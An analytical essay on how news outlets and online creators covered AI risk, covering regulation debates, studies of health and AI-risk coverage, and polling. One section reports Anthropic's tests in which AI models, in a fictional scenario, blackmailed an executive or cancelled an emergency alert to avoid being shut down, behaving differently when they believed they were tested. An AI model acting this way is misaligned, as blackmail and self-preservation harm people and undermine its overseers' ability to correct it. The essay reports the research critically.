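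On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Within three days, news outlets had given readers very different impressions of it.

| Source | Date | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
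| Amodei's essay | 30 November | Careful choices can make the risks very small; pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" |
| Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* | 30 November | Congress may pass AI rules once Democrats take control in January |
| Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* | 1 December | Amodei is lecturing Congress again, to a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic |
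| VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* | 2 December | AI leaders are begging someone to stop them |

VandeHei and Allen's column covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together, under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" Someone who saw only that headline would think Amodei wanted the opposite of what he wrote. Stanton, in Newsweek, followed the essay much more closely, quoting it at length and adding two professors' views on whether Congress would act. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves.

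### A full text or a follow-up question

These essays are the best argument for direct publication, because anyone can check headlines and critics' claims against them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Amodei believes the public should trust the AI industry to regulate itself. But the September essay called for governments to require outside evaluators, and in November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The argument is weaker for politicians' posts on X, which are usually too short to set out a position in full. It also depends on people reading the essays, and probably far more people read the headlines.

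The case against direct publishing is that the speaker decides which objections to answer. In September Amodei mentioned that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, and moved on. Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, asked who would pay the evaluators working inside Anthropic, as an interviewer might have. He argued that evaluators paid a fifth of what the staff beside them earned would end up applying for jobs there, while matching staff pay would mean taking money from investors in the company they were supposed to check. Amodei had pointed out that banks have government supervisors on site, but Karpf replied that those supervisors have the force of law behind them. He thought Amodei was sincere, but not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic to the public.

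Karpf raised this on a specialist website five days after the essay appeared. An interviewer might have raised it the same day. A reporter could also have drawn a partial answer to Sacks's point about permission from either man. A company can slow down on its own, and in November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until January. But companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which is why Amodei wanted government help.

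Reporters can also uncover what a speaker has not published. On 16 October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was weaker than a rival bill before Congress and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that Anthropic, long seen as the champion of safety, was now on the defensive. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that by 24 October politicians in Washington had come to see AI leaders in general as a liability.

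Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on X that the draft turned an older policy proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything a company wants, but thought this one was a very bad sign as late as September. Cimino's explanation is plausible, since companies often negotiate for less than they ask for in public. But anyone who had read only the September essay would have known that Amodei wanted AI to slow down without knowing that his company was showing Congress a bill that left the slowdown out.

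## Is platform content about AI risk less accurate than newspaper coverage?

Someone who read only Amodei's September essay had his exact words and still a poor idea of what Anthropic was showing Congress. An account can be right in every sentence and mislead, so comparing platforms with newspapers takes more than counting mistakes. It helps to ask three things about any account of an AI risk:

- whether the facts are right, such as names, dates, numbers and what happened
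- whether each risk gets space in proportion to the evidence for it
- whether uncertainty survives, so that a researcher's "might" does not turn into "will"

Platforms might do worse on all three, because creators have no editor and some read from paid scripts. People also trust social media less than newspapers, but trust reflects reputation and is weak evidence of accuracy.

Proportion is the hardest of the three to judge, because experts disagree about how large the risks are. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. With about 8 billion people alive, that implies more than 800 million expected deaths, while an estimate of one in 100,000 would imply 80,000. An editor who believed Hubinger could fairly claim to be following the evidence by putting AI on the front page every day, and so could an editor who believed the lower estimate and gave more space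 to road accidents.

Editors don't allot space by expected deaths alone, because reporters can interview victims of present harms but not of a future extinction. Anyone who complains that platforms exaggerate extinction risk, or that newspapers neglect it, is relying on an estimate of the risk that others reject. It is easier to check whether a post or article mentions risks and whether it keeps the conditions that researchers attached to a finding.

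### Health advice from chatbots on five channels

The most direct comparison of platforms and the press is about the use in health of large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 62,783 English-language articles, posts and videos from December 2022 to December 2024 that contained at least one health term and one term for a language model. They used an AI model to remove irrelevant items, such as complaints about people "abusing" ChatGPT to write essays, which left 21,773.

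| Channel | Items | Median length (words) | Gave wider social or political context | Explained how the models work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | 31.5% | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 12.7% | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 6.2% | 1.1% |

The last column covers items that explained, for example, that a language model generates probable text without really understanding it, while a search engine retrieves existing pages. Knowing this helps people see why a chatbot might invent a medical reference. Nearly a third of YouTube videos gave this kind of explanation, but hardly any newspaper articles did.

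Bad information, including wrong answers, invented sources and deepfakes, was the most frequently mentioned risk on every channel. It appeared in 78.9% of news items, 76.1% of YouTube videos and 56.8% of research press releases. Risks to individuals, such as relying too heavily on a chatbot for a decision, appeared in 61.5% of news items and 61.9% of YouTube videos. TikTok and Reddit users mentioned risks less often. The possibility that chatbots might damage human care and support came up in only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts.

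YouTube resembles a newspaper far more than it resembles TikTok in its mentions of risk. Zhou and colleagues point out that YouTube carries many lectures, talks and tutorials, some of them from organisations. Treating "social media" as a single category would hide this difference between the platforms.

In other respects YouTube is closer to TikTok. Videos on both platforms had the most positive tone, while news was about neutral. YouTube videos gave wider context about a third as often as news did. On both video platforms, speakers used more words of certainty, such as "never" and "definitely", and fewer tentative ones, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". One example was the promise that "they are the doctors you can always trust". This is the best available evidence that platform content conveys uncertainty less well, but it is indirect. People say "definitely" more readily in conversation than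 in an edited article, and word counts do not show whether the certainty was justified.

Length probably explains much of the gap between the two video platforms. The median TikTok video has 228 words. Suppose that every stretch of 228 words, on any channel, had a 10% chance of mentioning a risk. The chance would then be 10% for a median TikTok video, 34% (1 − 0.9^3.9) for a median news article, which is 3.9 times as long, and 78% for a median YouTube video, which is 14.2 times as long. The 10% is invented, but the calculation shows that TikTok creators could mention risks much less often than YouTubers without being more careless. Accounting for length also favours the press, since news articles mentioned risks about as often as YouTube videos in little more than a quarter of the words.

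The sampling also favours the press. To exclude fringe outlets without normal editorial standards, Zhou and colleagues included only news outlets that an independent ratings site judged reliable or of mixed reliability. They applied no such filter to YouTube or TikTok.

An AI model also did the labelling. When the researchers checked 100 items by hand, its risk labels scored 0.74 on a measure where 1 means no errors. Labelling errors could therefore explain the small gap between 78.9% and 76.1%, but the gap between 31.0% and 0.2% is much too wide for that.

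The study's limits matter more for conclusions about AI risk in general. It covers one subject, and its data end in December 2024, or in August 2024 for TikTok, where a technical fault stopped collection. It recorded whether people mentioned a risk but not whether what they said was true. In health, the usual failing on TikTok was too little warning, whereas critics who say platforms drive panic about AI have a different kind of content in mind.

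### The most-watched explanations

Padilla (2026), in *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries*, looked at what popular creators tell people AI is. From 60,603 videos from 2023 and 2024, Padilla selected the 31 Spanish-language videos whose titles asked what artificial intelligence is and that had more than 10,000 views.

Almost all of these creators explained AI by comparing it with human intelligence, describing machines that think, reason or decide as a person would. One, on a mathematics channel, defined it as a branch of mathematics. Explanations of how the technology works were rare and thin. One creator said artificial neurons come to understand information as a baby does.

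This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that 31.0% of YouTube videos explained how the models work. The samples differ in language, subject and popularity. Zhou and colleagues included lectures that few people may have watched, whereas Padilla chose videos by their views. The explanations that most people see may be worse than the average explanation on the platform.

Six of the 31 videos raised the possibility of a machine uprising, in some cases with AI seizing nuclear weapons. Padilla concludes that alarmist accounts are "prevalent", a strong word for about one video in five, especially as the same creators were mostly optimistic about work and the economy. Padilla did not judge whether the videos defined AI accurately, because experts have not agreed on a definition. The study did not compare the videos with newspaper explainers, which might well use the same image of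 a thinking machine.

### Newspapers disagree about proportion too

Newspapers differ widely in how much space they give each AI risk. This complicates the claim that platforms give the wrong risks too much space, which assumes that the press gives them about the right amount. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 12,385 articles reporting harm from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 on English-language news sites in six countries. An AI model sorted the harms into seven categories, four of which appear below. An article could report several kinds of harm, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

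| Country | Economic and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

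Some of these differences may be reasonable. Unemployment is a more urgent subject in South Africa than in most countries, so its newspapers could be serving their readers well by concentrating on economic harm. Still, a British creator who focuses mostly on deepfakes and scams would have an emphasis similar to that of the British press but different from that of the South African press.

Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, as judged by a ratings site. Deliberate misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 36.7% of left-leaning outlets'.

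Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones (36.1% against 24.9%), but this category includes very different complaints. Those in right-leaning outlets included Google's Gemini picturing the American founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots favouring the left. Left-leaning outlets described mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

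When covering AI safety failures, right-leaning outlets focused on dangerous abilities and the loss of human control, including human extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. This contrast is based on examples rather than counts, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

Allaham and colleagues then compared the press with academic papers that classify AI risks. Misuse appeared in 71% of the papers and ranked third, against second in the news. Misinformation appeared in 46% of the papers and ranked seventh, but had a larger role in the news. These differences don't show that newspapers got the proportions wrong, because a paper that classifies risks tries to list all of them, while a news article usually describes one event. Even a perfect match would show only that journalists agree with academics, not that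 the coverage is accurate.

The sample also leaves out much of the press. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had links to, partly because of paywalls, so they mostly measured free news. Free news may be closer to what people see on their feeds, but it is weaker evidence about the newspapers that policymakers read.

Newspapers that take their subjects from companies' announcements can report each announcement accurately and still leave readers with the companies' idea of what matters. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) called their study of British AI coverage *An Industry-Led Debate*, though it appeared four years before ChatGPT. As Allaham and colleagues summarise it, right-leaning outlets stressed automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy.

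### How the 96% figure lost its conditions

None of these studies counted factual mistakes. Tracing one finding from its source shows how mistakes arise and whether the press or creators are more likely to introduce them.

The finding comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 report on tests of 16 AI models from several companies. In the best-known test, the model played Alex, an assistant that managed email at an invented company. It could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers never told the model to blackmail him, but they made blackmail look like the only option that would work by implying that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. They also kept rewording the prompts to make two of Anthropic's own models more likely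 to misbehave.

They ran each version 100 times per model. These were the results for Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's flagship:

| Version of the test | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| The company had turned against the model's assigned goal, and a new model with the opposite goal was about to replace it | 96% |
| The same, with an added instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
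| A new model was about to replace it, but there was no conflict over goals | 86% |
| Neither threat | 0% |

In another version, the researchers asked Claude to first consider whether it was in a test. Claude wrote that it was in a test in 64.8% of 500 runs, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs, and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. That works out to a blackmail rate of about 19% across the two groups. Anthropic cautioned that what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

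An accurate short summary might be that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a fictional scenario that left it little alternative. Most of these details were lost as the figure spread.

The first loss of accuracy probably started in Anthropic's report, which opened with a chart of five models with blackmail rates of 79% or more. Only much later did it show all 16, including GPT-4o at 15%, Claude Haiku 3.5 at 10%, Qwen3-235B at 9% and Llama 4 Maverick at zero. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, wrongly said that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* contains the same error. In the trade press, eWeek went further with the headline *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*. That headline is partly defensible, since Llama 4 Maverick did blackmail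 in 12% of runs after a small change to the prompt, but "all" suggests much more uniform behavior than rates from zero to 96%.

Fortune's headline gave a blackmail rate of up to 96% when models' "goals or existence" are under threat, but that rate came from tests that threatened both. With the threat of replacement alone, the rate was 86%. By May 2026, Gadget Review's *Claude Learned Blackmail From Hollywood* was giving 96% as the rate for shutdown threats in general. It also wrongly named ChatGPT, a rival company's product, as the chatbot that had behaved like a film villain.

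News organisations usually kept the fictional setting in the article and dropped it from the headline. Nolan's article explained that the researchers had forced a choice between failure and harm. The headline of FOX 5 DC's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* reads like an account of real events, but the article describes fictional scenarios. More than three months after the report, Burke (2025) covered it for LADbible, an entertainment site with a large social media following, under a similar headline, *Shocking report finds AI willing to let humans die to avoid shutdown*. People may see only the headline on a feed, so a newspaper article with accurate text can still mislead people on a platform.

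The part about letting humans die came from a separate test, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived". The executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Seven of the ten models Anthropic reported on cancelled the alert more than half the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also collects news reports about AI incidents and hazards in a public database. After the first stories in May 2025, OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) carried an AI-generated summary in which models had "issued blackmail threats against engineers". The summary described these as research experiments but left out that the engineers were fictional.

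### Where the video put the conditions

Creators' versions varied more than the press's did. One widely shared video opened by telling viewers that an AI model had blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down, that researchers "didn't even hint at it", and that a model had then "literally tried to murder" someone, according to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025). Neither the employee nor the victim existed. The claim about hinting is also hard to defend, because the researchers had closed off the alternatives. The video cited Fortune (2025) for its opening claim, but Fortune's first report on the blackmail test mentioned that testers had prompted the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions.

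The video is probably the Species one that Drew Spartz retitled from "blackmail" to "murder". Its creator published a reference list titled *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. Asmongold TV's reaction clip, *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, replays the same opening but begins with a version of the murder title.

The list is more thorough than most newspaper articles could offer, with a source for each claim and the moment at which it appears in the video. Nearly all its numbers match Anthropic's report. It also shows when each condition came up:

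| Time in the video | What viewers heard |
|---|---|
| 0:02 | An AI model blackmailed an employee |
| 0:16 | An AI model tried to murder an employee |
| 0:39 | Anthropic was running "an experimental sting operation" |
| 2:06 | Claude and Gemini chose blackmail more than 95% of the time |
| 5:21 | An instruction cut the rate from 96% to 37% |
| 9:50 | The rate was 6.5% when the model believed it was in a test, and 55% when it believed the scenario was real |

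The video runs for at least 13 minutes. If people watched about a third of it, as they did with AI in Context's films, the average viewer left after four or five minutes, having heard the blackmail rates but not how much an instruction reduced them. Many newspaper readers also stop after a few paragraphs and can miss context in the same way. But putting the most frightening claim first, without context, suits the way YouTube pays creators.

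Other creators were less accurate. In *THE MACHINES HAVE CHOSEN DEATH*, the podcast Weird Darkness told its audience that AI systems "have a survival instinct" and dated the experiment to June 2024, a year too early. Anthropic had said it was unclear how much of the behaviour came from any desire for self-preservation and how much from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

The most careful popular account also came from a creator. The YouTube channel AI Explained began *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* by saying that language models won't typically blackmail anyone and had done so only in the lab, when "backed into a corner". The presenter mentioned the unreachable board and the forced choice, and explained a problem that Anthropic had raised about its own test. In a story, a detail such as an affair usually matters later, a convention known as Chekhov's gun, so a model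 trained on stories may use the affair because the plot seems to call for it. The presenter argued that this explained the blackmail better than a wish to survive.

The AI Explained video did exaggerate. The presenter said in the first minute that every model "you have heard of" would resort to blackmail, and only much later that the rates ran from almost never to very often. But the video gave its audience more of the conditions than most of the headlines did. So did *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that passed on the report's caveats. Summify, a service that summarises videos automatically, left the conditions out when it answered a question about the AI Explained video. Its answer was that all AI language models are capable of blackmail, with no mention of the lab.

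In May 2026, Anthropic offered an explanation close to the presenter's. The Next Web (2026) quoted the company's researchers as saying they believed the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If they are right, frightening stories about AI helped cause the behaviour that creators then reported as alarming.

By then the 96% figure was out of date. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had not attempted blackmail in any of the tested scenarios. This is an improvement, but it may not carry over to real use, because Claude Opus 4 had behaved far better when it wrote that it was being tested. A headline or video from 2025 that gives 96% as the rate for "AI" still reaches people who have no reason to check which model it describes.

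The reassurances also became outdated. In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no case in which a model had resorted to blackmail outside a test, and AI Explained was right to tell viewers so. By the summer of 2026, AI companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. Those cases involved hacking, not blackmail, but while the other video could leave viewers too alarmed, someone who watches AI Explained's careful one now could come away too relaxed.

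## Does seeing this content change what people believe about AI risk?

A misleading video does not necessarily mislead its viewers. They may doubt it, forget it by the next day, or already believe what it tells them. Content about AI risk could change any of three things:

- awareness, or whether someone has heard of a risk
- belief, or how likely they think it is
- salience, or how much it matters to them compared with other problems

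People's awareness of AI risk, their belief in it, and the priority they give it can change separately. Someone who saw Coxon's thread might have learned that AI researchers fear extinction, decided that the researchers were wrong, and remained more worried about the rent. Someone else might have believed the warning for years but only begun to rank it above inflation after a week of coverage.

### Headlines about extinction

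Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

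One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

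The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
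| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting data. If all 69 were false, about three would still be expected to pass that test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they adjusted the p-values upwards to account for the number of tests.

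The headlines changed belief slightly. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not moving. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. Only the drop of 0.42 points out of ten in May favours the distraction hypothesis, but it narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same rating, so any real fall was probably smaller than 0.2 points.

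In June, participants in every group rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and less likely to cause it. But they rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact, which suggests that many were not picturing the end of humanity when they thought of existential harm.

The experiments have limits as evidence about platforms. The texts imitated a newspaper and did not come from a creator the participants knew and liked. The clearest effect was on the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi suspected mixed likelihood with impact. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, so the ratings are weak evidence of salience, which only shows when people have to choose between risks.

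Attention might also shift in ways that surveys of individuals cannot detect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but notes that they leave open whether talk of extinction changes what governments regulate or what funders pay for.

### Following creators for months

People who follow a creator may watch dozens of videos and come to feel they know the person. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tried to reproduce this during the 2024 US election campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. In August they recommended five unfamiliar creators to each person in the main groups, using software to match the creators to the person's interests.

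A recommendation alone had a modest effect on what people watched, and so did paying them an extra dollar for each creator they followed. The researchers therefore also offered some participants $20 for each quiz they passed on the creators' videos, with nine quizzes given two weeks apart. By December, these participants had watched 11 to 15 videos per creator, or 55 to 75 in total. The main results come from this group.

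| Creators people followed | Share of videos that were political | What happened to followers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly political, with a progressive slant | 77% | More liberal policy positions, and the larger change in views of the parties |
| Mostly apolitical, with occasional progressive videos | 20% | More liberal policy positions, probably with more effect per political video |
| Non-political | 10% | Somewhat more conservative positions |

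The effects were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of the population to a position more liberal than 54% of it, and a shift of 0.2 would make them more liberal than 58%. Participants who followed either kind of progressive creator also knew more about politics and gave more to liberal causes than to conservative ones, but they were no more likely to vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways.

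The videos made for the study's partner programme, the Better Internet Initiative, dealt mainly with climate change, democracy, the economy and health rather than AI. The effect of videos about AI risk therefore has to be inferred, and it could be larger or smaller. Many people have less settled views on AI than on political parties, which should make them easier to persuade. But viewers have no experience of extinction comparable to paying a medical bill, which may make videos about it less persuasive.

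The researchers think they may have underestimated creators' influence, because people feel closer to creators they choose than to ones they are paid to watch. That is plausible, but people also tend to choose creators they already agree with, which leaves less room for their views to change. Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long experiment with college students that found no change in attitudes.

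People who followed non-political creators moved to the right, probably because they spent more time on platforms where conservative content was doing well, and this accounts for part of the gap between them and the other groups. Some authors also help run the Better Internet Initiative, which paid many of the creators, although only the academics on the team handled the data.

If the results do carry over, they bear on how AI safety groups spend their money. The Frame Fellowship wanted most of its creators' posts to concern AI. In the experiment, creators who rarely touched on politics seemed to persuade more people with each political video, and their followers rated them as more trustworthy. A science or cooking channel that covers AI twice a year might therefore persuade more people per video than a channel that covers only AI. But Chmel and colleagues did not vary how many political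 videos each creator made, so the difference could come from other differences between the creators.

### The argument for jobs and children

Campaigners want to get people to act, which is harder than changing what they believe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is the wrong subject for getting people to act. They advise campaigns, so they have an interest in the answer. Two work at the Seismic Foundation and another at Blue State, a campaign agency, and they all want tighter rules for AI, including rules to prevent catastrophe.

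One paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction may fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, and when they get one, they cling to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, which nobody can do with an AI takeover. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies apply to AI risk.

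Google searches are one measure of public attention to AI risk. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in late May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They then fell, and the first international AI safety summit that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot.

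Seismic's surveys show that many people worry about AI but see other problems as more important. In June 2025, it polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). In that survey and others, around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But when Seismic asked about important problems, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

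The most direct test, in October 2025, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times. Forcing a choice prevents people from calling every message important, as they can on a rating scale.

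Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Those on weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those on inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One odd message lowered the score for mental health: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

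The test measured which of the 18 messages people preferred, not how many people would act on them. A forced choice produces a ranking even if all the messages worked or none did. People are also poor judges of what would make them sign a petition. The emails that followed the Siliconversations video are better evidence of action, but its viewers had chosen to watch a channel that covers AI, so their response doesn't show what the general public would do.

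The paper's reasoning also suggests that its conclusion could soon be out of date. It discusses a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and which the paper credits with raising the salience of the issue. It attributes the film's success to the many people alive in 1983 who remembered bombed cities. By that logic, extinction messages might do better after the summer of 2026, when AI systems broke into real companies' networks, than they did in October 2025. Repeating the test would be a cheap way to check this.

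All of this is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi. Headlines about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous without making them want to do anything about it.

### What Americans say about AI

The main poll since Coxon's thread comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, just over two weeks after the thread. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties' supporters, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

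About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. That seems to conflict with Seismic's result, in which jobs came out well ahead of existential risk. The difference may come from the question, since AP-NORC let people call both goals important, and "human control" can mean a person checking a chatbot's decision about a loan. Views may also have changed in the eleven months between the two studies, when AI companies disclosed several serious incidents.

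The interviews behind the numbers show more mixed views than "too fast" suggests. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job. He imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. His fear is about his own life, but he has not experienced what he fears, so the fear must have come partly from what he had read, watched or heard.

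Earlier polls show no clear trend. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Trippenbach and colleagues found 71% of Americans concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% worried about its use to stir up political chaos. The same paper reports a 2024 Gallup survey that suggested concern about AI's harms was falling, and other polls in which worry about job loss and deepfakes was rising. It found no strong evidence up to late 2025 that fear of extinction was growing. Since each pollster asked a different question, a rise in one survey and a fall in another could both be real.

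### Data centres

Opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is better documented because Pew asked the same questions twice in 2026. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) gives the share of adults who said data centres were mostly bad for each of the following.

| Mostly bad for | January 2026 | 20 July–9 August 2026 | Change in points |
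|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| People's quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

The later survey had 10,548 respondents, so changes of this size are far too large to be sampling error. Coxon's thread cannot have caused them, because they happened before it was posted.

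Other polls found majorities against local construction at about the same time. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans surveyed by Gallup in the spring opposed an AI data centre in their area, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (YouGov, 2026) covers a poll that ended on 31 August, eight days before the thread. It also found that 51% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good for it.

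People experience noise and rising electricity bills directly, but they may still rely on platforms or other sources to judge what data centres have to do with them. A family can see that its electricity bill has gone up, but the bill does not show how much of the increase is due to a data centre. The family has to hear about the connection from a neighbour, a local newspaper, a politician or a TikTok video.

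Most people also know little about data centres. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports a June poll in which few respondents claimed to know a lot about them, and Kennedy notes that many Americans are unsure about or unfamiliar with them. Yet the largest rise in Pew's survey concerned the quality of life of people living nearby, which respondents who have never lived near a data centre can only know about second-hand. Protests spread during those months and state and local politicians spoke out, so the press and platforms had plenty to report.

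Harold Zucker's research in the 1970s suggests that media coverage should matter less for household bills than for distant dangers. Data centres do not fit neatly into either group, because people are familiar with energy costs but not with their cause. People may learn from coverage what to blame for a problem they already have. Testing this would require comparing areas with similar rises in electricity prices but different amounts of coverage, which national polls cannot do.

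Concern about data centres also doesn't reliably indicate concern about AI, since a person might oppose a data centre near their home and still use a chatbot every day. But the two concerns may be becoming more closely linked. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), covering a different poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had risen over the previous year.

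### Before and after September

For most questions about AI, the polls needed to compare opinion before and after Coxon's thread on 8 September do not exist, so the thread can't serve as a natural experiment. AP-NORC's figure of 64% comes from after the thread, and without an earlier poll that asked the same question of the same kind of sample, nobody can tell whether it had risen, fallen or stayed level.

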